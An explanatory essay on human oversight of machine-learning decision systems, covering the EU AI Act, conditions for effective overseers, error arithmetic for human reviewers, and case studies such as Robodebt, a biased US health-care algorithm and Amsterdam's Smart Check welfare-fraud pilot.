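# Human oversight of machine-learning decisions and the paradox of machines monitoring machines

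## What it means for people to oversee machine-learning decisions

Human oversight of machine-learning decisions means assigning people to monitor an AI system while it is in use and to intervene when its decisions are wrong or harmful. Hospitals, welfare agencies, insurers, lenders and employers now use systems that recommend or make decisions about people, and the usual safeguard is a person who can check the result and overrule it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. But Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that there is no agreed standard yet for telling whether oversight is effective.

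### From a case to a decision

In a hypothetical benefits office, a model decides 10,000 claims a week and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. Software first turns each claim into a row of numbers, such as declared income, household size and months since the last claim. The model is a formula with adjustable weights. Engineers train it on past claims whose outcomes they already know, using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs are close to those outcomes. The weights then stay fixed. The model gives each new claim a score from 0 to 1, which is higher the more the claim resembles those the office paid in the past.

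A model's score becomes a decision only after somebody picks a threshold. With the threshold at 0.6, a benefits office pays a claim that scores 0.61 and refuses one that scores 0.59, although the model barely separates them. Raising the threshold to 0.7 means fewer ineligible people get money, but more eligible people go without. Training the model can't settle which of those mistakes is worse, so the threshold is a policy choice, even when it sits unnoticed in a configuration file.

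*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring system of this type. Applicants record video answers, one module transcribes them, and a second module, which its developers trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each new applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Bad audio can garble the transcript, more so for applicants whose first language isn't English, and a garbled transcript can lower the rating. A hiring manager who sees a rating of 54 percent can't tell whether it reflects the applicant's answers or bad audio.

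An official could read a formula with four weights and argue with it, but many models have thousands or millions of weights, each feeding into others, and no single weight corresponds to a reason such as "undeclared income". Even a weight that an official can interpret may only reflect a correlation in past cases. Explanation software can help by estimating which inputs affected a score the most. But human checks matter most in unusual cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, warns that such tools mostly clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limits in unusual ones.

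### Overseeing, using and commanding

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when the risk calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to designate these people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Someone who merely uses a system may notice a mistake, but does not have the job of looking for one. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues give the example of patients talking to a mental-health chatbot, who use the system but are not part of its oversight personnel.

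Different people may use and oversee a system, but one person can also do both. The hiring manager uses the system when she sorts applicants by score, and oversees it when she asks whether the score is fit to use for a particular applicant. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) see a problem with this double role, because a manager's job is to invite the strongest candidates, and sometimes the only available remedy for an unfair score is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper.

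Writers use "oversight" in different senses. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for governance or review after the fact. By their definitions, a caseworker who stops a wrongful refusal before the letter goes out is exercising control. The distinction is useful because preventing a failure requires different measures from dealing with one afterward. The AI Act, however, uses "oversight" for intervention while the system runs, and the wider sense is more convenient when the same caseworker both stops errors and reviews past decisions.

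*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists the traditional models of oversight as human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the first two by what happens if the person does nothing. If a refusal letter in a benefits office waits until a caseworker clicks "approve", she is in the loop, because no letter leaves without her. If the letters go out at five o'clock unless she stops one, she is on the loop. A well-known scale of automation levels places these arrangements next to each other, at levels 5 and 6, as if the second were just slightly more automated. Baum and Laux treat the difference as one of kind, and they seem right about the causal structure.

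Baum and Laux also make a stronger claim, that true oversight always belongs to the switch position. On their account, someone who must click "approve" on everything, and does so without judgement, is a component of the process rather than its overseer. That point is persuasive, but the AI Act doesn't fit the broader claim neatly. For certain systems that identify people, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which is clearly a gate. Baum and Laux could reply that these two people hold both roles at once, which their account allows. In practice, a reviewer, meaning a person who checks individual machine decisions and can change them, may hold either position, and the difference matters a good deal.

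A person in command decides whether the organisation uses the system at all, and for which cases. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a governance committee restricts an AI tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it handles badly. Neither needs to look at any scans to do this. Article 14 also provides for a narrower power, which lets an overseer decide not to use the system in a particular situation. A caseworker with only this narrower power can set aside one odd score, but if every score this month looks odd, she needs somebody else to switch the system off.

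### Three layers of oversight

Oversight is rarely one person's work, and Gaube and colleagues divide it into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient. In systemic oversight, people review many decisions together and can retrain or redesign the model, or change the work around it. A typical example is a designer watching for drift, a change in the cases or in what the right answer is that makes a trained model less accurate over time. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital compliance officer orders retraining because of patient reports.

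The hiring system shows the benefit of dividing oversight into layers. A manager sees one applicant and perhaps one bad recording. A technician who compares ratings across groups could notice that applicants with a foreign accent score lower month after month, a pattern that no single interview would reveal. The compliance officer then judges whether the pattern amounts to unfair treatment. People in every layer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and they can pass a problem to another layer when they can't fix it themselves.

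The boundaries between types of oversight are a little blurry. Gaube and colleagues, for instance, describe compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, but their hospital example relies on reports that arrive afterwards. A more practical worry is that overseers may leave problems to each other. When Gaube and colleagues documented the hiring case in their template, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. Extra layers of oversight help only if everyone knows who should handle each problem. In the benefits office, a caseworker might reverse one wrongful refusal, an analyst might notice that refusals of self-employed claimants have doubled since spring, and a legal officer might decide that the office must reopen those cases. If the caseworker assumes that the analyst will spot such patterns, and the analyst has heard no complaints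 from the caseworkers, the office won't reopen the cases.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A person can be appointed as an overseer and still be ineffective. Sterz and colleagues take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four things an overseer needs to achieve this, and count an overseer as effective only if all four are present.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer clearly lacks it when the stop button doesn't work, but managers can also take it away. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

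Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what might go wrong, and what an intervention would achieve. The knowledge needn't be perfect. A benefits caseworker lacks epistemic access if her screen shows "refuse, 0.42", she has twenty seconds to decide, and the claimant's documents are in a different database.

Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out, which includes staying focused. Sterz and colleagues illustrate its absence with a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's attention drifts. This lapse comes more from the job than from the person doing it.

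An overseer also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk with due regard for everyone else's interests. The EDPS finds this missing in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that between 2016 and 2019 matched tax records against welfare recipients' declared income and issued debt notices. Staff had a formal duty to review the notices and, in theory, the power and understanding to stop the bad ones. But their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed notices without proper review. Blaming the staff's intentions seems a bit unfair, since management set the targets. Sterz and colleagues allow for management's role, because they include job design and role conflicts in what undermines an overseer's intentions.

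They also argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so that an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has good intentions. Conversely, an office that gives a reviewer no power to override decisions should not blame her for the errors, although Gaube and colleagues note that overseers do end up as scapegoats.

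The account is weakest as a practical guide in its use of the word "sufficient". An overseer needs sufficient power and sufficient knowledge, and knowledge is sufficient when it is enough to achieve the aim. Sterz and colleagues leave this vague on purpose because different settings need different amounts. That is reasonable, but it means that nobody can confirm the conditions by inspecting the overseer's post alone. Langer and colleagues, writing on compliance testing, make a similar point about checklists. An auditor can confirm that there is a stop button and a training course without learning whether the overseer ever catches any errors. Finding that out requires a study that counts the errors caught, which is expensive, and the result may not apply to another office.

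### Two tests of success

Error counts need a comparison, and there are two obvious ones. To pass the machine-alone test, the model and its reviewers together must make fewer errors than the model would by itself. To pass the people-alone test, their results must be at least as good as what people would achieve without the model. A system can easily pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose that the benefits office's caseworkers, deciding all 10,000 claims unaided, would get 150 wrong. The office instead has them review the model's decisions. They catch and correct 60 of its 200 errors, a hit rate of 30% (the share of wrong decisions that a checker flags). They also overturn 30 of the 9,800 correct decisions by mistake, a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% (the share of correct decisions that a checker flags as wrong). The weekly total is

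200 − 60 + 30 = 170 errors.

That is 30 fewer than with the model alone, so the office could truthfully report that its oversight works. But claimants would have done better by 20 decisions a week if the office had never bought the model.

Now change the figures. Unaided caseworkers would get 400 claims wrong. As reviewers they catch 40 of the model's errors and overturn 100 correct decisions, about 1% of them, so the total is

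200 − 40 + 100 = 260 errors.

This is a large improvement over the old manual process, but the reviewers have added 60 errors a week compared with the model alone. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones here by 49 to 1, so reviewers who overturn even a small share of the correct ones can add more errors than they fix, even if they fix a fair number.

Gaube and colleagues don't state the two tests in this form, but they rank effective oversight by how demanding it is. The least demanding level is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. Next comes error detection, and then synergy, which at its fullest means that people and the system together outperform either alone. The second version of the benefits office has some error detection, since its reviewers catch 40 mistakes, but it is still worse off for having reviewers. Many people hope that combining people and machines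 will produce synergy. According to Sterz and colleagues, critics reply that the evidence doesn't show anyone can produce it reliably, and the EDPS lists the belief that human-machine combinations work better as a flawed assumption.

Error counts leave out severity, so wrongly refusing someone the rent money counts the same as overpaying someone else by a few euros. The people-alone test is also hard to apply in an office that has already retired its manual process, because the office can't easily find out how well that process worked.

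### Who checks the checker

Sterz and colleagues report critics' objection that organisations often adopt a system in the hope that it will outdo fallible people, then appoint the same fallible people to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this complaint about industrial automation in 1983 and concluded, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Reviewers follow bad advice from machines and override good advice often enough to make this a serious worry.

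One response is to give the reviewers software of their own. An automated monitor watches another system's inputs, outputs or behaviour and raises an alarm. In anomaly detection as Manheim and Homewood describe it, nobody watches continuously, and a person steps in when the alarm goes off. The hiring system in Gaube and colleagues also has a monitor, which tracks audio quality and transcription errors so that the manager knows which scores to distrust.

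But the manager now depends on the tool. If it misses a garbled transcript, the applicant's low score arrives without a warning and looks like any other low score. Gaube and colleagues sensibly ask organisations to write down how their oversight technology might fail. Organisations then need a person or another machine to watch for those failures, but people check machines poorly, and another machine will need a checker too.

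## Judging decisions from outside, against the system's purpose

Any checker, human or machine, needs something to compare a decision with. The model's thousands of weights rarely help with this, and Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that a reviewer can do without them. An office can state a system's purpose, meaning what it is meant to achieve for the people it serves, without mentioning weights. A reviewer can then check whether the decisions achieve that purpose.

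### Design and outcomes

Kroll borrows a distinction from logic, where one can define a collection by a rule for membership or by a list of its members. By analogy, people can understand software intensionally, through what its designers wanted it to do and why they chose this design over the alternatives. They can also understand it extensionally, through its inputs, outputs and effects on people.

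To understand the design, a reviewer asks who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how anyone knows the finished system meets the requirements. Kroll thinks answers always exist, at least informally, because somebody decided the system was fit for use. In aviation and other safety-critical fields, engineers write the answers down in an assurance case, a document that has to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

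Reviewers also need to examine outcomes, because outsiders seldom see design records and designers can't foresee everything. One of Kroll's examples is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

Kroll concludes that calling a system inscrutable is a category error, and that opacity comes from the people who control the information rather than from the technology. This fairly describes many offices, where an official who says that nobody can know why the model refuses so many self-employed people often means that nobody has looked. For machine learning, the claim goes a bit too far. As Kroll later acknowledged in *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020), when engineers leave the details of a rule to a learning algorithm, the rule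 does not get even the basic scrutiny that a hand-written rule gets. An engineer may be able to explain why she trained a model on past decisions and still not know what rule resulted. These systems therefore have to be judged mostly by their outcomes.

The later chapter also separates two meanings of "correct". Engineers usually call a system correct if it meets its specification, the written or coded rules they build and test it against. But one can also ask whether those are the right rules, which means comparing the system with its purpose. The answers can easily differ when the specification relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the system is meant to achieve.

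Hand-written software has this problem too. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that decided whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. The software handled the answer exactly as specified.

### Reviewing the benefits office

The purpose of the benefits office is to pay everyone who is eligible and no one else. But its model learned from clerks' past decisions, so its specification is to decide as the clerks did. Those decisions are usually a good proxy for eligibility.

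Suppose the office's rules let people prove their income with either payslips or a tax return, but busy clerks have for years refused claims without payslips. A self-employed cleaner applies with her tax return. The model gives her a score of 0.31, well below the threshold of 0.6, and refuses her claim. The clerks would have refused it too, so the office's accuracy test, which compares the model with the clerks, counts the decision as correct even though she was eligible. The decision satisfies the proxy but not the system's purpose, and a monitor that tests only the specification will pass it.

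To find such cases, reviewers need to turn the purpose into something they can check. "Eligible" becomes a list of questions about the day of the claim, such as whether income was below the limit and who lived in the household. The reviewers answer these from documents and, if necessary, a phone call. They shouldn't see the model's score while doing this, since it may sway them. It also helps if two reviewers judge some of the same claims separately. If they often disagree with each other, their disagreements with the model are weaker evidence that the model is wrong.

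Then they choose cases. Complaints are a poor source, because many people who lose a claim never complain. Say that the office pays 8,000 claims a week and refuses 2,000. A random sample of 800 claims would contain only about 160 refusals, so the reviewers draw 400 refusals and 400 payments instead, each at random, and scale the results up. They find 24 wrongful refusals and 4 wrongful payments:

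24/400 × 2,000 = 120 wrongful refusals a week

4/400 × 8,000 = 80 wrongful payments a week

Together these make up the 200 errors the office already knew about, but a refusal is six times as likely to be wrong as a payment. The 80 is a rough estimate because the sample contained only four errors, and the true figure could be from about 20 to about 200.

Next, the reviewers break the refusals down by group. Of the 400 in the sample, 80 went to self-employed people, and 16 of those (20%) were wrong. Among the other 320, only 8 (2.5%) were wrong. Scaled up, 80 self-employed people a week lose money they are entitled to.

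Finally, the reviewers trace the pattern to a design choice. If the threshold were at fault, the wrongful refusals would cluster just below 0.6, but the cleaner's score is far below that. So the reviewers submit pairs of invented claims that are identical except for the proof of income. Replacing the tax return with a payslip showing the same income raises the score from 0.31 to 0.74, which shows that the model responds to the type of document. It learned this from the old files, in which clerks had made the same mistake by hand. The remedy is to correct the past decisions and retrain the model. If the office lowered the threshold far enough to approve the cleaner's claim, it would also pay many people who aren't eligible.

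### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known real case of a misleading proxy comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined commercial software that selects patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. The software automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. It did not use race as an input. The team compared its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

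The software's specification was to predict each patient's medical costs for the year, and by that standard it treated the two groups about equally. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But the programme's purpose was to help people with complex health needs, so the team compared the same scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system.

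They then tested whether the choice of proxy was responsible by training new models that differed only in the label, the quantity that a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted cost and 26.7% in the model that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The second model's highest-risk group accounted for less of the total cost, 12.1% instead of 16.5%, but this drawback seems small if the aim is to help sick people.

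The retrained models are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve than the paper's most striking figure, which is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that swaps healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups are equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation uses the patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which is not available when a model makes its prediction.

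Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. It's hard to blame the doctors because, like the hiring manager, they saw only one case at a time.

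### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications to send to investigators. The city put the model through a series of tests before any permanent adoption. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a project that followed nearly every recommendation for responsible AI. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers, all of which a reviewer can check from outcomes.

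The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out nationality, gender, age and postcode. Its engineers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so the proxy was an investigator's verdict that a case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that these verdicts were partly subjective.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the algorithm's first version by group. In the table, "blameless" means the application did not warrant an investigation.

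| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Blameless and flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Flagged, out of blameless applicants | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Blameless, out of flagged applicants | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The measures give different results because the share of blameless applicants in the data differs between the groups. If the wrongly flagged made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of blameless Dutch applicants, then about 53% of Dutch applicants were blameless. The same calculation gives about 40% for non-Dutch applicants. A model that flagged 30% of the blameless people in each group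 would wrongly flag 16% of all Dutch applicants and 12% of all non-Dutch applicants, so it would be equal on one measure and unequal on another.

When groups differ like this, an imperfect model can't equalise every measure of bias at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

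The city then ran the model on a year of recent applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Engineers changed the weight of different groups in the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, an employee then checked the model's results, and the city would decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for its citizens.

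In the pilot, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged, women by 22 percent. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If half of 1,600 applicants are men and the model wrongly flags 12% of them, a 22% gap between women and men comes to about 21 people, which chance could plausibly produce. Investigations probably rose because the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. The city could have raised the threshold. But the pilot failed by the city's own standard, and the city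 learned this from outcomes. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that people can read far more easily than most, but its readability hadn't revealed the problem.

The process was still biased after the city stopped the pilot, because it went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It's unclear how directly the pilot compared the model with the caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the manual process, so no comparison was possible.

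### Responding to the right reasons

A model can also reach mostly correct decisions for bad reasons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a "tracking" condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. Kroll's 2018 paper illustrates the point without using the term. A lender's model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. The correlation could be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and people can borrow a suit once they know the model uses clothing.

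Reviewers can test for tracking from outside with paired claims, as they did in the benefits office. Changing a fact relevant to eligibility, such as income, should be able to change the decision, but changing an irrelevant fact shouldn't. The cleaner's claim fails this test because changing the type of document changes the decision even though her income stays the same. An error count alone wouldn't reveal this problem. If the office had few self-employed claimants this year, the model could score very well and then do badly when more of them applied.

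The condition doesn't settle which reasons are relevant. Smart Check used the number of addresses an applicant had on file. An investigator may see several addresses as a reason to look closer, while an applicant who has had to move often may see this as a penalty for being poor.

### Cases without outcomes

Refusals are hard to review by their outcomes. A lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Amsterdam's training data covered only people whom the city had already investigated. If reviewers in the benefits office checked payments but not refusals, the number of wrongful refusals could be anything from 0 to 2,000 a week. Appeals would narrow that range only slightly, since people who appeal differ from people who give up.

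How serious this is depends on whether the missing fact exists. The cleaner either was or wasn't eligible on the day she applied, and the office can find out later by investigating a random sample of refusals. This works, though it costs money and bothers some claimants. But nobody can look up whether a refused borrower would have repaid, so the lender has to either grant a random few of the loans its model would refuse, and accept some losses, or rely on guesswork.

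Obermeyer and colleagues mostly avoided the difficulty because patients had medical records whether or not they joined the programme. The team still had to check that the programme hadn't changed patients' health enough to distort the comparison. Amsterdam's tests only partly avoided it. Experts reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, but the city relied on its caseworkers' judgement for those the model did not flag, so an error that both the model and the caseworkers missed would have counted as a correct decision.

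### Disputed purposes

People may also disagree about what a system is for. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefits recipients and advocates, which wanted the city to drop Smart Check. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. By his standard, Smart Check would have failed even if it had been accurate and unbiased. The purpose of the health-care software is similarly ambiguous. One aim of the programme was to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was reasonable for that aim.

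Reviewers can only judge decisions against some purpose, and who should set that purpose is a separate question. They can proceed while people disagree about it. The same 800 claims can serve both an official who worries about overpayments and an advocate who worries about wrongful refusals, provided that the reviewers report the two separately. In Amsterdam, people could see that the pilot had missed the city's own targets without first agreeing on what welfare policy is for.

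### What outsiders can't find out

Casper and colleagues (2024) stated another objection in the title of their paper, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can send a system inputs and analyse its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the system's operation, and white-box access adds the weights and the full internal activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists "outside-the-box" access, which covers material around the model, such as training data, source code and documentation.

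*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that an investigator with white-box access and the training records can in principle connect a failure to particular training data, compare the weights of different versions, or look for a planted back door. A regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only inputs and outputs. However, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour in real use that controlled tests miss, and no single party sees everything.

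Outsiders can sometimes make up for poor access to a system with more data or computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) offers a method for working out when this is possible. In the benefits office, reviewers could establish that the model favours claims with payslips by testing enough invented claims, but they couldn't learn this way whether the pattern came from the clerks' old habits or from a programmer's mistake.

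The objection is therefore right about diagnosis. Obermeyer and colleagues say that in their own field, too, outsiders without the training data and the target can only guess why a disparity arises. But for their own diagnosis they needed to know how the software was designed, above all that it predicted costs. They didn't have to interpret individual weights, which fits Kroll's view of where to look. Even deeper access doesn't guarantee an answer. Lighthouse Reports had Smart Check's code and several versions of a fairly readable model, and still found it hard to tell what caused the decline in the pilot.

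Outside review is better at detecting failures, at least common ones. A failure that affects one claim in 10,000 has less than a one in ten chance of turning up in a random sample of 800 claims. Detection also depends on cooperation. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run, and the city sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of altered numbers, but it had to trust the city, which couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

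### Explaining a single decision

Error rates don't help a claimant who wants to know why the office refused her. If her letter says "no payslips on file", she can reply that the rules accept a tax return. Explanations of single decisions are most useful for such replies, because they let people correct mistakes in cases the office might never sample.

Some philosophers think high-stakes systems don't need to be explainable if they are accurate enough. They argue that a hospital that prefers a less accurate but explainable system will miss more diagnoses. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, replies that people usually decide how to act on a system's output, and may rely on it too much or too little if they can't tell why it recommends something. He adds that organisations use explanations to work out what to change when a process goes wrong.

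Buijsman concedes that current methods of explaining AI outputs typically fall short of these goals. He proposes requiring an explanation of the final decision instead of the AI output. A caseworker could use an opaque model as long as she makes the decision herself for reasons she can state. This seems sensible for refusals, although an office that bought the model to save labour would save less.

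The right explanation also depends on who needs it and what they will do with it. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, notes that someone concerned with safety may only need to know when not to trust a system, while someone anticipating failures in a new setting may need to know about its training data. Members of the public judging whether the office should use the model at all need an account of the model's design. *Transparency as design publicity*, which builds on Kroll's work, recommends explanations that help the public decide whether automated decisions are justifiable.

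Kroll is wary of relying on explanations of individual outputs. Software can produce an explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and if the answer is plausible, the explanation probably will be too. Explanations given one at a time also hide patterns. The benefits office could truthfully write "no payslips on file" to 80 self-employed people a week, and none of them could tell from their own letter that the office had refused the other 79 for the same bad reason.

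## How well people catch wrong machine decisions

The reviewers who audited the benefits office's 800 claims had documents and time, and could not see the model's score. A caseworker who checks decisions as the system makes them may have only a few minutes, with the machine's answer already in front of her. Whether she improves the results depends on how many wrong decisions she catches, how many correct ones she overturns, and how many were wrong to begin with.

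### The break-even point

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people try to pick out a signal from similar-looking noise. Here the signal is a wrong decision. Every claim gives the reviewer some reason for suspicion, such as a date that doesn't match, even when the decision is correct. She flags a claim when her suspicion passes a certain level. Her hit rate, h, is the share of wrong decisions she flags, and her false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct decisions she flags.

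Both rates depend on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong decisions from correct ones, and on her response threshold, which is how much suspicion she needs before she flags a claim. (The model's own threshold of 0.6 is a different thing.) If she lowers her response threshold, she catches more errors but also overturns more correct decisions. To raise h without raising f, she has to become more sensitive, perhaps through training or better documents. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for correct decisions and another of the same width for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

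d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z(h) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share h of the area to its left. A reviewer who flags wrong and correct decisions equally often has a sensitivity of zero.

Now suppose that a share p of N decisions is wrong and that the office reverses every decision a reviewer flags. The model alone makes N·p errors. The reviewers remove N·h·p of them and add N·f·(1 − p) new ones, so review lowers the number of errors only if

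h·p > f·(1 − p).

Put differently, more than half of the flagged decisions must really be wrong.

In the benefits office, p is 2%. Reviewers with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% sound fairly competent. They catch 120 of the 200 errors, but they also reverse 490 of the 9,800 correct decisions:

200 − 120 + 490 = 570 errors.

With the same hit rate, they would break even at a false-alarm rate of 0.6 × 0.02/0.98, or about 1.2%.

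Telling these reviewers to be more cautious about reversing decisions would help less than one might expect. Their sensitivity is about 1.9, and at that level the response threshold that minimises errors gives a hit rate of about 14% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.13%. They would then catch 27 errors and reverse 13 correct decisions, leaving 186 wrong decisions a week instead of 570. The office would still be paying people to check 10,000 claims in order to prevent a net 14 errors. Caution would not raise the reviewers' sensitivity, which would have to be about 2.5 for them to catch 60% of the errors and still break even.

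### What the calculation assumes

The rise from 200 errors to 570 depends heavily on the office reversing every flagged decision. If a colleague instead re-examines the flagged claims and judges 90% of them correctly, she confirms 108 of the 120 real errors and wrongly reverses 49 of the 490 correct decisions, so the total falls to 141. To do this, she has to re-examine 610 claims a week.

The formula also counts all errors equally. Suppose the reviewers check only the 2,000 refusals, of which 120 are wrong. At the same rates, they approve 72 people who were entitled to money and 94 who weren't. The office makes 22 more errors than before, but many people would accept that result because a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than an overpayment.

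The share of wrong decisions matters most. About 400 of the weekly refusals go to self-employed people, and about 80 of those are wrong. If the same reviewers check only these 400, they correct 48 errors and introduce 16 new ones. The same reviewers can therefore make the office's results much worse or noticeably better, depending on which claims they receive.

In these examples, h and f stay fixed regardless of what the reviewer sees on her screen or how rare errors are. In experiments, both rates change with the machine's advice and with how often the machine is wrong.

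### Doctors with a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI system starts to fail. The 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for every recording. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system had malfunctioned.

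Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Some participants also classified the recordings without the AI, and their accuracy without it stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings hadn't become harder.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the 58% is the hit rate. In the first block the AI made one error in ten recordings, but participants who had its help got 19% wrong. Their false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations they rejected, must therefore have been between about 10% and 21%, depending on how often they caught the AI's error. They failed the machine-alone test in that block, since the AI would have done better without them. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people did unaided, so they failed the people-alone test.

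Few participants noticed the decline in reliability. Only six (12.5%) mentioned it afterwards without prompting. When the team asked directly whether the system had changed, the figure rose to 37.5%.

Half of the participants had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Researchers have proposed this technique, called cognitive forcing, because people who have already examined the evidence may be harder to sway. It did not improve accuracy in this study. In the last block, the participants who judged first scored 52% and the others 65%. With 24 people in each group, that gap is less than two standard errors, so it's only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

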